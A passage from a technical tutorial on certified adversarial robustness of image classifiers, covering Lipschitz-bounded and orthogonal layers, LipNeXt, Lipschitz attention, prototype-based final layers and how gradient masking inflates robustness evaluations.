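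With a single input, θ = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2·ReLU(x) = −|x|, which bounded ReLU networks without such a connection can't represent exactly.

CPL divides by the square of the largest stretch, so one strongly stretched direction weakens the layer's effect in all others. *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) gives each hidden unit its own divisor in the SLL layer,

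f(x) = x − 2θD⁻¹ ReLU(θᵀx + b),

where D is the same diagonal matrix as in AOL. The AOL inequality then guarantees that the subtracted part is never too large.

### Why convolutions complicate matters

A convolution is also a linear layer. With 64 channels and images of 32 × 32 pixels, its matrix has 65,536 rows and as many columns. All the entries come from a small learned filter, but giving this filter a length of 1 doesn't make the matrix orthogonal. For example, a filter with the weights 0.6 and 0.8 has length 1. If it slides along a row of pixels that are all 1, every output is 1.4. If the pixels alternate between 1 and −1, the outputs alternate between 0.2 and −0.2. The filter amplifies the first pattern by 40% and reduces the second to a fifth.

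These patterns are the lowest and highest frequencies in the row. If the image wraps around at its edges, a convolution treats each frequency separately. With c channels, it multiplies the c values at each frequency by a c × c matrix of complex numbers. The convolution preserves length if all these matrices do, so a program can apply the Cayley transform or the block reflector to each matrix. But every layer must then convert its input to frequencies and back, even after training. Converting the filter back once after training wouldn't help, because the resulting filter would usually be as large as the image.

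*Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019) works on ordinary pixels and builds each filter from small orthogonal pieces. A small network of this kind, called BCOP, classified 64.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and certified 50.0% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Unlike many image networks, BCOP can't skip pixels to produce a smaller output. LipSSD uses adaptive orthogonal convolution, a newer construction that allows skipping by combining BCOP with a second factor. *Orthogonium* (2026) collects adaptive orthogonal convolution, SOC, AOL and SLL in a software library.

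LipNeXt, by Hu and colleagues, replaces convolutions with pixel shifts and orthogonal matrices. Each shift moves some channels by one pixel up, down, left or right and leaves the others in place. This only rearranges values, so it preserves the length of the activation vector if values pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite edge. Orthogonal matrices mix the channels before and after each shift, so over many layers the network combines information from distant pixels.

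They justify this design with a theorem that if a single-channel convolution preserves length, its filter has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1, so the convolution can only shift the image and perhaps reverse its sign. To see why, suppose a filter along a row of pixels has several non-zero weights, and the outermost two are p and q. Take two images, each with one pixel set to 1 and the rest to 0, with those pixels just far enough apart that the outputs overlap at one position. The two images are perpendicular, but the dot product of their outputs is pq, which isn't zero. A linear layer that preserves all lengths also preserves right angles, so a convolution with this filter can't preserve length. The argument requires the filter to be small relative to the image, a condition missing from the printed theorem. Without it the theorem can fail, since on a ring of three pixels the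 filter (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) preserves length.

Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 depends strongly on the share of channels shifted. It was 53.6% with no shifts, 73.2% with a quarter of the channels shifted, and 67.4% with all of them shifted. Hu and colleagues suspect that shifting every channel erases the information about where a feature was.

### Certified accuracy on photographs

BRONet is Lai and colleagues' network of block reflector layers. LiResNet is an earlier residual network whose training penalizes estimated spectral norms. The table gives accuracies in percent, and "extra" means training also used images from a generative model.

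| Data and ℓ2 radius | Network | Parameters | Unperturbed | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 |
| | LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 |
| | LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 |
| | BRONet, extra | 68 million | 87.2 | 78.3 |
| | LipNeXt, extra | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | BRONet | 86 million | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| | BRONet, extra | 86 million | 52.3 | 40.7 |
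| | LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| ImageNet, 1 | LiResNet | 51 million | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 41.0 | 22.4 |

LipNeXt is the newest classifier design that Brau and colleagues discuss in their October 2026 tutorial. It certifies more images than BRONet, but the difference on CIFAR-10 is only 0.6 points when the two models are the same size. On ImageNet at a radius of 36/255, a LipNeXt with two billion parameters is half a point ahead of a BRONet with 86 million parameters that was trained on extra images. LipNeXt's lead at a radius of 1 is larger, at eight points, but it is over a LiResNet with about one fortieth as many parameters.

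LipNeXt's more important result may be that it keeps improving as it grows, since earlier bounded networks soon stopped benefiting from greater size. In a test on 400 ImageNet classes at a radius of 1, making the layers four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Extra depth helped less, as going from 8 to 32 layers added almost four points and 128 layers were hardly better than 32.

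The method used to bound the layers seems to make only a small difference to certified accuracy. Lai and colleagues put seven kinds of layer into the same overall architecture and trained all versions with extra images. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 ranged from 76.4% for LOT to 78.3% for block reflectors. Layers with only a penalty on their spectral norms reached 78.1%. LOT may have come last because it needed so much memory that its network had two of these layers instead of twelve.

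The training loss had a larger effect. Of the 2.3 points that BRONet gained over LiResNet on ImageNet, 1.3 came from a new loss and 0.5 from the block reflectors. The loss is

−T · (1 − p)^β · log p,

where p is the probability of the correct class after subtracting a fixed offset from its score and dividing all scores by T. The offset forces the correct class to win by a margin. As p approaches 1, the factor (1 − p)^β shrinks the loss, so training concentrates on images whose margins are still small. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, the median certified radius was 0.284 with this loss and 0.258 with cross-entropy.

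A network trained for small radii may not be the best at large ones. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 108/255, the smaller LipNeXt certified 45.9% and the larger one 43.3%, while an AOL network from 2022 certified 49.0%. The AOL network was less accurate on unperturbed images, at 71.6%.

### What an ℓ2 radius guarantees in ℓ∞

The 73% that LipNeXt certifies at 36/255 and the 40% that ℓ∞-distance nets certify at 8/255 can't be compared, because the radii use different norms. If an attacker changes each of n values by at most ε, the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation can reach √n·ε. An ℓ2 radius of r therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only

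r/√n.

Dividing an ℓ2 radius by the square root of the number of input values gives the ℓ∞ radius it guarantees. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, and √3,072 is 55.4, so an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 guarantees 0.65/255 in ℓ∞, less than one brightness level. Covering an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 would take an ℓ2 radius of 443/255, about twelve times the usual 36/255. For ImageNet images of 224 × 224 pixels, which have 150,528 values, even an ℓ2 radius of 1 guarantees only 0.66 brightness levels in ℓ∞.

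Converting an ℓ∞ certificate to ℓ2 also gives only a weak guarantee. The ℓ2 norm of a perturbation is never smaller than its ℓ∞ norm, so a network certified at 8/255 in ℓ∞ is also certified at 8/255 in ℓ2. The conversion guarantees nothing at larger ℓ2 radii. For example, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 could change one value by 36 levels, while the ℓ∞ certificate covers changes of at most 8.

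An ℓ2 radius of 108/255 on CIFAR-10 converts to an ℓ∞ radius of 1.95/255, close enough to the common ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 for a rough comparison. The largest LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at this radius, although it was trained on extra images. Melis and colleagues, who trained for ℓ∞ directly, certify 65.1% at 2/255. Conversion can still be useful where direct ℓ∞ methods are weak. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* mentions state-of-the-art ℓ∞ results obtained by converting ℓ2 guarantees from randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote.

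### Rounding errors and other tasks

The proofs for bounded layers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) presents inputs for which rounding errors invalidate the certificates issued by a formally verified program. The paper's own certifier, which accounts for rounding, takes milliseconds per input and loses little certified accuracy at 32-bit precision, except on CIFAR-10. At 16-bit precision it certifies nothing. This limit matters for LipNeXt, which gets some of its speed from training in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with even fewer digits of precision. A strict proof for such a network would require checking the finished weights and running the classifier at higher precision.

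Bounded layers can also certify outputs other than a single label. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, use them in networks that assign a class to every pixel of a street scene. Each pixel has its own margin and certified radius, but the attacker has one ℓ2 budget for the whole image. The method bounds the number of pixels that can change class by adding up the squared radii, smallest first, until the next one would push the sum above the squared budget. If the smallest radii are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 and the budget is 0.2, the first two squares add up to 0.02 and the third would raise the sum to 0.06, above the limit of 0.04, so at most two pixels can change class. Certifying an image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels takes less than a tenth of a second, and the method is about 600 times faster than randomized smoothing.

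Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, certify sets of possible labels that contain the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The network's Lipschitz constant limits how much an attack can change each label's score, and this limit determines how many labels to add to maintain that probability under attack.

### Why attention has no Lipschitz constant

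Transformers, the networks behind most language models, rely on attention. Their input is a sequence of vectors called tokens, which may represent pieces of text or patches of an image. For each token, attention computes a weighted average of all tokens, with weights that depend on how well each one matches the given token. The match score is usually a dot product, and a softmax turns the scores into weights by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

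Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that dot-product self-attention has no Lipschitz constant in any ℓp norm. This is true even when each token is a single number. Let the tokens be 0, s and −s, and let the score of a pair be the product of its two numbers. The first token has a score of 0 with every token, so its output is the plain average. If it rises slightly above 0, its weights shift towards s and away from −s. A larger s makes the weights shift faster and puts the averaged values further apart, so the output's rate of change grows with s². In general, this rate grows with the variance of the tokens, which has no upper limit.

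Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with a negative squared distance,

score = −‖xᵢW − xⱼW‖² / √k,

where W is a learned matrix and k the length of the vectors being compared. The unnormalized weights are then Gaussian functions of distance, much like the outputs of RBF units. A token always has the highest possible score, 0, with itself, and the weight of a distant token falls exponentially. In the example, the output for the first token now changes at a nearly constant rate:

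| s | Rate of change, dot product | Rate of change, squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.42 |
| 10 | 67 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 6,667 | 1.00 |

Standard attention multiplies the two tokens in a pair by different matrices, but this repair requires the same matrix for both. Otherwise, two tokens that are far apart could both score higher than the token itself, and the variance could again grow without limit.

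The bound still gets worse as the sequence gets longer. A single token at distance s has a weight proportional to e^(−s²), but N such tokens together have N times that weight. They can dominate the average until s² exceeds about log N, so the variance can grow to roughly log N. Kim and colleagues' bound also grows like log N in the ℓ∞ norm. In ℓ2 it grows like √N · log N, because a change in one token can affect all N outputs. With the weights held fixed, going from 50 to 1,000 tokens makes the ℓ2 bound about nine times as large.

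Dot-product attention also has a Lipschitz constant if the tokens are restricted to a limited range, but the constant depends on that range and can be very large. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) shows that the constant can grow roughly like √N when the sequence length N is within certain bounds.

Kim and colleagues tested their version of attention on character-by-character text prediction, not on adversarial inputs. With eight layers, the error was 1.017 for dot products and 1.024 for squared distances. Dividing each attention layer by its Lipschitz bound raised the error to 1.079, but using 16 such layers lowered it to 1.029. The dot-product version failed to train with more than ten layers at a fixed learning rate, while both distance versions trained with 18. So far, Lipschitz attention has been more useful for stable training than for certification. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer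 with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

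## Distance units in the final layer only

An image classifier usually has two parts. A large network turns the image into a list of numbers called features, and a last linear layer turns the features into class scores. Some designers replace only the last layer, which avoids the trouble of training many layers of distance units. They give each class a learned point in feature space, called its prototype, and the network predicts the class whose prototype is nearest to the image's features. LeNet5, a digit recognizer from 1998, already used distances to one point per class in its last layer, as Habib Zadeh and colleagues recount.

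### Unbounded regions and rejection

Suppose the body outputs two features, and the prototypes of classes A and B are (2, 0) and (0, 2). An image with the features (3, 1) lies 1.41 from A's prototype and 3.16 from B's, so the network predicts A. A linear layer that uses the prototypes as its weights also predicts A, with scores of 6 for A and 2 for B.

At (30, 10), the linear scores are 60 and 20. The gap is ten times as large, and a softmax makes A practically certain even if no training image had features near this point. A's region has no outer limit. The distances at (30, 10) are 29.7 and 31.0, so the input resembles neither class. A network that rejects every input at a distance of more than 3 from the nearest prototype accepts the first image and rejects the second. The accepted region consists of a disc around each prototype, or a ball when there are more than two features.

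Habib Zadeh and colleagues argue that small changes to many pixels can move an image into empty regions where a linear layer makes confident predictions. Rejecting inputs in those regions blocks such attacks, but it doesn't stop a perturbation that moves the features close to the wrong prototype.

### Why the boundaries stay flat

Without rejection, the switch to distances changes less than it seems to. The boundaries stay flat, as in a shallow RBF network with Gaussians of equal width. The squared ℓ2 distance from features z to a prototype p is

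‖z − p‖² = ‖z‖² − 2p·z + ‖p‖².

The term ‖z‖² is the same for every class, so it cancels when the network compares classes. The nearest prototype is therefore the one with the highest 2p·z − ‖p‖², which is the score of a linear layer with weights 2p and bias −‖p‖². The distance layer and this linear layer make the same prediction for every input.

The probabilities also match if a softmax receives the negative squared distances. At (30, 10) the squared distances differ by 80, so A is again practically certain. Unsquared distances give the same flat boundary but limit the confidence, because by the triangle inequality they can't differ by more than the distance between the two prototypes. That distance is 2.83 here, which caps A's probability at 94%.

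If all prototypes have the same length, the biases cancel too, and the nearest prototype is the one with the largest inner product. Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025) use this arrangement in *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*. Their prototypes lie on a sphere and also serve as the weights of a linear layer, and the resistance has to come from adversarial training of the earlier layers.

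The boundaries between classes bend if the distance measure differs from class to class. They also bend if a class has several prototypes, in which case they consist of flat pieces. Rejection adds curved boundaries around the accepted regions.

Flat boundaries have one advantage, which is that the distance to them is easy to compute. For an input nearest to pᵢ, Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, give the ℓ2 distance to the boundary with pⱼ as

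(‖z − pⱼ‖² − ‖z − pᵢ‖²) / (2‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖).

At (3, 1) this is (10 − 2) / 5.66 = 1.41. A simpler certificate takes half the difference between the two unsquared distances, which gives only 0.87. It needs only the triangle inequality, so it works for many other kinds of distance. Voráček and Hein can still compute the exact radius efficiently for ℓ2 distances when each class has several prototypes, but they prove that the same problem is NP-hard for ℓ∞ distances.

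### Deep networks with rejection (2018)

Habib Zadeh and colleagues combined a rejection threshold with a more flexible distance. Their output for class k is

d_k = ‖A_kᵀz + b_k‖₁,

where z holds ten features from a small convolutional body. In their attack experiments, the learned matrix A_k reduces these features to two numbers. The training loss adds the distance to the correct class and, for each wrong class, max(0, λ − d_j), which pushes that distance up until it reaches λ.

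Without rejection, this network classified 99.22% of MNIST test digits correctly, compared with 99.06% for the same body with a linear final layer. For the attacks, Habib Zadeh and colleagues lowered the threshold until accuracy on unperturbed digits fell to 98% or 95%. The stricter setting therefore rejects about 4% of the digits that the network would otherwise classify correctly.

The two-number outputs weaken the geometric argument. An input's features can change by any amount in eight of the ten dimensions without changing d_k, so each class's accepted region is an unbounded tube instead of a ball.

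The attacks used Foolbox, a standard software library, with default settings and no fixed perturbation budget. For each of 100 test digits, the attacker tried to produce each of the nine wrong classes. The table shows how many of the nine attempts succeeded on average. "Noise" means training on images with added random noise.

| Last layer | FGSM | Repeated FGSM steps |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.80 | 1.03 |
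| Linear, noise | 2.18 | 1.16 |
| Distance, 98% accuracy | 0.79 | 3.93 |
| Distance, noise, 98% accuracy | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Distance, noise, 95% accuracy | 0.15 | 0.03 |

Noise made the distance network much harder to fool but didn't help the linear one. Without noise, the repeated attack succeeded more often against the distance network than against the linear one, but it needed perturbations more than three times as large, so the success counts are hard to compare. The attacks also seem weak, since an undefended network should not withstand eight of nine attempts when there is no fixed limit on perturbation size.

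A stronger attack, L-BFGS, also often succeeded against the distance networks. Its average perturbation, converted to an ℓ2 norm, was 3.2 for the distance network with noise at 98% accuracy and 2.1 for the linear network with noise. This difference is real but far smaller than the table suggests. The stricter threshold didn't increase the perturbation needed.

When an attack could produce any wrong class, the network usually rejected the altered digit, which Habib Zadeh and colleagues counted as a successful defence. But these attacks only lower the correct class's score and aren't designed to keep the input within the threshold, so they weren't adapted to the rejection rule. The usual definition of robust accuracy counts a rejected digit as a failure, as it does the silent outputs of Grezes's network. That may be too harsh for a bank, which can send a rejected cheque to a clerk, but not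 for a car that has to recognize a stop sign.

Later work looked for anomalies in more than the last layer. *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (2019) uses features from several layers, so an attacker has to make all of them look normal.

### Certificates for a prototype network (2024)

Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, replaced the threshold with a proof. Their classification-by-components (CBC) classifier uses learned points that don't belong to any one class. A Gaussian unit measures how strongly an input matches each point, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each class's score is a weighted sum of the matches and mismatches that count as evidence for it, with weights that add up to 1. For example, if an input matches one point at 0.9 and another at 0.2, a class that gives weight 0.6 to the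 presence of the first and 0.4 to the absence of the second scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.86.

By the triangle inequality, a perturbation of size r changes every distance by at most r, so a match of the form exp(−distance/σ) can shrink or grow by a factor of at most e^(r/σ). Saralajew and colleagues assume that every match changes in the most harmful way at once and solve for the r at which the winning class could lose its lead. If classes count only presence as evidence and all points share the same σ, the certified radius is

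(σ/2) · ln(winning score / runner-up score).

With σ = 1 and scores of 0.8 and 0.1, this gives 1.04.

The experiments used squared distances, for which the bound is much looser. In this example, the certified radius r solves 3r² + 2βr = 1.04, where β is the distance from the input to the farthest learned point. The radius is 0.22 if β is 2 and drops to 0.05 if β is 10, even though a point that far away has a match of e⁻¹⁰⁰ and no influence on the scores.

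Saralajew and colleagues tested these classifiers directly on MNIST pixels, with an ℓ2 budget of 1. GLVQ is an older nearest-prototype classifier, used here with two prototypes per digit. All figures are percentages.

| Classifier | Unperturbed | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ | 80.5 | 59.6 | 32.3 |
| CBC | 87.4 | 68.1 | 0.2 |
| CBC trained to maximize its certificate | 87.8 | 62.8 | 15.2 |
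| CBC with distances to learned subspaces | 95.9 | 84.5 | 0.0 |

The third classifier's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 15.2% to 62.8%. Saralajew and colleagues attribute the low certified figure to the repeated use of the triangle inequality, and the effect of β supports this explanation. The classifier with subspaces shows the problem most clearly, because it did best under attack but had no certificates at all. Training for the certificate raised certified accuracy by 15 points but lowered accuracy under attack by 5.

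GLVQ's certified figure is probably also too low, because it comes from the half-difference rule. The exact distance to the boundary is never smaller than the half-difference, and it was much larger in the two-class example above.

Saralajew and colleagues used AutoAttack with its recommended settings and did not adapt it to Gaussian units. They mention that some units became so narrow that their gradients were too small for learning. Gradients that small can also keep a gradient-based attack from finding adversarial inputs. AutoAttack includes one attack that uses no gradients, which reduces this concern but does not remove it. Saralajew and colleagues say it is unclear why all their classifiers without a body, including those not trained for robustness, resisted the attacks so well.

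### The body can undo the guarantee

The central objection to changing only the last layer is that its certificate covers changes to the features, while an attacker changes the image. If the earlier layers turn a tiny change in the image into a large change in the features, even a large certified radius in feature space does not guarantee robustness to small changes in the image.

Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, state the condition that would repair the guarantee. If the body has a Lipschitz constant of L and the last layer's prediction is fixed within a radius r of the features, the whole network's prediction is fixed within

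r / L

of the image. With r = 1.41 and L = 10, the radius for the image is 0.14. A body made of constrained linear layers would satisfy the condition by construction.

None of the classifiers above that have a body meet this condition. Habib Zadeh and colleagues used an ordinary convolutional body with no bound. Saralajew and colleagues obtained their certificates for a network without a body, and they note that with a body the proof applies only to the features. Their deep version reached a competitive 87.8% accuracy on a dataset of 200 bird species, but it is a different design from the one with the proof. It compares features by normalized inner products, because networks with exponentials on top of a deep body did not train reliably.

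Voráček and Hein instead changed how they measure the perturbation. Pixel distances classify CIFAR-10 images poorly, so they used LPIPS, which measures the distance between images' features in a fixed network and better matches human judgements of similarity. According to Khan and colleagues, the resulting classifier had 80.3% accuracy on unperturbed images and 40.5% certified accuracy. The guarantee covers perturbations bounded in LPIPS and does not carry over to ℓ2 or ℓ∞ bounds.

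Khan and colleagues tried to limit how much the body amplifies perturbations by adding random noise to each training image and penalizing the network if the features moved by more than L times the size of the noise. This takes little computation, but random directions are rarely the ones that move the features most. With a target of L = 0.032, the trained network still exceeded the limit on 25% of sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, so r/L is not a valid certificate.

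Measured resistance improved on MNIST. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, the network with prototypes and the penalty kept 52.9% accuracy under PGD, while every network without the penalty fell to almost zero. On CIFAR-10, the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that another attack found averaged 0.194 for the prototype network, with or without the penalty.

Khan and colleagues also compared final layers on the same frozen body. On MNIST without the penalty, fooling the prototype layer took an average ℓ2 perturbation of 1.57, against 0.91 for the linear layer. They attribute this kind of advantage to the margin built into the prototype rule. But with one prototype per class, both layers have flat boundaries in feature space, so their shape can't explain the difference. Either training placed the boundaries better or the attack worked less well on the prototype layer. The gradient attacks used a loss designed for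 prototypes on that layer and cross-entropy on the linear one, with a single random start. Copying the prototypes into the equivalent linear layer would have allowed the same attack on both.

### Sensitivity and the decision rule (2026)

Wang (2026) argues in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* that distances are less sensitive than inner products, which makes them more robust but worse at telling similar classes apart. Wang compares relative changes. In a standard ImageNet network, the features are almost perpendicular to the weights of the wrong classes, at 90.0 degrees on average, so those inner products are close to zero and a small change is proportionally large.

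Suppose the features have length 10, a weight vector has length 1 and the angle between them is 89 degrees. Their inner product is 0.17 and their distance is 10.0. A change of length 1 in the features can alter either by up to 1, which is 570% of the inner product but only 10% of the distance. A prediction depends on the gaps between scores, not on each score's relative change, so comparing relative changes can't establish that distances are more robust. Wang acknowledges that the analysis covers individual scores and doesn't settle the effect on the prediction.

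The proposed layer is a hybrid that sits on a frozen, adversarially trained body. It starts from two sets of prototypes:

- A running average of each class's features over the training data.
- An average of the features in the current batch of images, grouped by the class that the original linear layer predicts.

A learned linear map mixes the two prototypes, and the score for each class is the negative ℓ2 distance to the mixed prototype. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and the training batch size is 64, so at least 936 classes have no image in the batch and get a batch prototype of zero. The second set therefore mostly reflects the linear layer's predictions.

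On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the hybrid raised four existing networks' accuracy under attack by 1.6 to 5.6 points and lowered their accuracy on unperturbed images by 1.1 to 2.5 points. The strongest network's accuracy under attack rose from 74.1% to 76.4%. On CIFAR-100 the gains were 0.4 to 1.8 points. The following results, in percent, are for one ImageNet network at a budget of 4/255.

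| Last layer | Unperturbed | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original linear layer | 78.5 | 58.3 |
| Distances alone | 76.5 | 55.1 |
| Hybrid without the running averages | 78.4 | 58.4 |
| Full hybrid | 78.0 | 60.6 |
| Full hybrid with inner products | 73.1 | 55.3 |

Switching only the rule to distances made this network 3.2 points less robust. Distances helped only within the hybrid, and even there the comparison with inner products is unclear, because the inner-product version was also five points worse on unperturbed images.

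Unlike the earlier works, Wang adapted the attacks to the design. The layer assigns each image to a single class, and a tiny change can switch that class abruptly, which makes gradient attacks unreliable. Wang therefore attacked two substitutes, the original linear layer and a smoothed version of the hybrid, and tested the resulting images on the real network. Wang also attacked the real network directly, using a method that doesn't need gradients.

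The gains are small enough to doubt. Images made to fool a substitute may fool the real network less often than a direct attack would, and the original networks faced direct attacks. Wang also used 40 attack steps instead of the usual 100. The CIFAR tests used only a quarter of the test images, so the smallest gain on CIFAR-100 amounts to about ten images. The batch prototypes raise the same question as the AdderNet defence that relied on batch averages, because the result for one image depends on the other images in its batch.

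## Testing whether a unit's resistance is real

Gradient-based attacks only work if the gradient shows which changes to the input raise the loss. Many units designed for robustness have gradients that provide little of this information. For example, an RBFI unit is almost flat far from its centre, and a unit that takes a maximum responds to only one input at a time. An attack can therefore fail even though adversarial inputs exist. This problem, called gradient masking, makes it easy to overestimate the robustness of unusual units.

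Suppose a score equals the brightness of a pixel, rounded down to the nearest hundredth. The score is constant between jumps, so its derivative there is zero and doesn't show FGSM which way to change the pixel. But an attacker who compares brightness levels of 0.45 and 0.55 sees the score rise by 0.1. Rounding the score removes the gradient without making the classifier more robust.

The loss can cause the same problem. If the correct class's score is 200 higher than any other, its probability rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, and the computed gradient of the cross-entropy is zero. Multiplying all of a vulnerable network's scores by a large constant can produce such a lead without changing any predictions.

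### Warning signs

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner listed several signs of gradient masking in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Each is a result that a properly working attack should not produce:

- One large step fools the network more often than many small steps, although the small steps could reach the same point.
- An attack that ignores the network's gradients does better than one that uses them.
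- Random perturbations fool the network where a gradient-based attack fails.
- Accuracy stays up as the budget grows, or stays above zero when the budget is unlimited.

MNIST allows a simple version of the last check. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every pixel of every digit into the same mid-grey. The images are then identical, so a classifier gives every one the same label, which is correct for at most about 11% of the test set. Any higher accuracy at this budget means the attack is too weak.

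A network can pass all these checks and still be vulnerable. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) therefore recommends that researchers also design attacks against their own defence, using everything they know about how it works.

### AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 to make weak evaluations less common. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses cross-entropy as its loss, and the other uses a ratio of score differences, which stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by a constant. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes to square patches of the image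 and keeps those that move it closer to being misclassified. It needs the network's scores but not its gradients.

AutoAttack uses preset settings so that evaluators don't choose weak ones, but it may not work against every kind of unit. Three of its attacks rely on gradients, which flat functions can make uninformative, and its random search can also miss adversarial inputs. An adaptive attack is designed for one particular defence. For example, the attacker can replace a flat function with a steeper one during the search, then test the resulting image on the unmodified network so that the substitution can't produce a false success.

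### How the attacks on RBFI networks fell short

De Alfaro tested four-layer networks on MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, and Agrawal and colleagues later repeated the tests with additional attacks. The table combines their results, in percent. "Ten signed steps" means FGSM split into ten steps of 0.03.

| Network and gradient | Unperturbed | FGSM | Ten signed steps | PGD, 2018 | PGD, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
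| ReLU | 98.62 | 1.98 | 0.06 | 67.40 | 81.20 |
| Sigmoid | 96.88 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 38.78 | 40.75 |
| RBFI, true gradient | 96.96 | 94.90 | 93.27 | 93.32 | 92.30 |
| RBFI, pseudogradient | 96.96 | 85.88 | 78.92 | – | 90.70 |

The ReLU results show that something was wrong with PGD. After FGSM, the ReLU network still classified about 198 of the 10,000 test digits correctly. The 2018 PGD test used the first 5,000 digits. Even if all 198 were among them, FGSM's perturbations would have reduced accuracy on those 5,000 to at most 4%. PGD could search the region containing these perturbations, yet it left accuracy at 67.40%, so it missed known adversarial inputs for more than half of the digits. The RBFI network's 93.32% accuracy under PGD is therefore poor evidence that the network is resistant.

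De Alfaro noticed the discrepancy and suggested a cause. FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget, whereas this version of PGD followed the gradient itself and so mostly changed the pixels with the largest gradient entries. The version from Mądry and colleagues avoids this by taking signed steps. AdaDelta, the optimizer that set the step sizes, may have weakened the attack further. With common settings, its steps become tiny when the gradients are far below 0.001, as they often are for a confident network. Raising the number of random starts from 20 to 100 made no appreciable difference in 2018. The 2019 attack used 100 starts but left the ReLU network with even higher accuracy, measured on the first 2,000 digits.

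FGSM and the ten signed steps worked well against ReLU units but had a different problem with RBFI units. The gradient passes through only one input of each RBFI unit, so the gradient of each of the network's ten outputs reaches only one pixel. Apart from ties, at most ten of the 784 pixels have a non-zero gradient, and FGSM leaves the others unchanged. The RBFI network's 94.90% is therefore its accuracy when an attacker changes about ten pixels, compared with nearly all of them for the ReLU network.

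Pseudogradients spread the feedback over many more pixels. When Agrawal and colleagues used them to attack the same networks, accuracy under ten signed steps fell from 93.27% to 78.92%, so at least 14 points of the networks' apparent resistance had come from poor attack directions. PGD was still too weak with pseudogradients. Using 100 random starts of 100 steps each, it left 90.70% accuracy on the first 1,000 digits, far more than the ten signed steps left on the full test set.

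The figure of 78.92% is also only an upper bound, and several tests could lower it. The simplest is to count a digit as correctly classified only if every attack fails on it. Agrawal and colleagues instead took the lower of two overall accuracies at each budget. An attacker could also drop the exponential from the last layer. Since e^(−z) always falls as z rises, comparing the ten values of z gives the same prediction without the flat regions. The attacker could also replace the maximum in every unit with an ℓp distance during the search, or use Square Attack, which needs no gradients. Neither of the two reports on RBFI units includes any of these tests.

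### What the RBFI proof settles

A proof of resistance doesn't depend on how good the attacks are. If Agrawal and colleagues used the correct interval rule in their program, more than 80% of the test digits are safe from every perturbation of up to 0.2. They describe the gap between the proven accuracy and the accuracy under attack as relatively small for perturbations up to this size.

At larger budgets, the proof's lower bound falls, eventually to zero. This happens because the intervals become too wide, so it doesn't mean that the network becomes equally vulnerable. In the earlier example of idealized AND units with a scaling factor of 3, the proof failed at the third layer for a budget of 0.2, and it fails at the second for 0.3. The true robust accuracy at 0.3 could lie anywhere between the proven lower bound and 78.92%.

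That upper limit is below the accuracy that some other designs are guaranteed to reach on MNIST at a perturbation budget of 0.3, so the RBFI networks must be less robust at that budget. The 2021 ℓ∞-distance net, which also received no information about neighbouring pixels, had a certified accuracy of 92.64% on the test digits. An ordinary convolutional network trained with CROWN-IBP, a certified training method, reached 92.98%.

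The comparison with adversarial training in the RBFI papers is less reliable. In de Alfaro's experiments, a ReLU network trained on PGD images resisted PGD best but did badly under FGSM and repeated signed steps. Adversarial training mostly makes a network resist the attack used to train it, and this PGD was weak. That weakness put the ReLU networks at a disadvantage in training as well as in testing. The convolutional network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 is a much stronger baseline. It kept 89.3% accuracy at the same budget, ten points more than the RBFI networks kept under the most effective attack against them.

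ℓ∞-distance nets have sparse gradients too, but their certificates limit how much this can distort the results. For the retrained CIFAR-10 network, even a perfect attack could lower the accuracy measured under PGD by less than two points.

### k-winners-take-all

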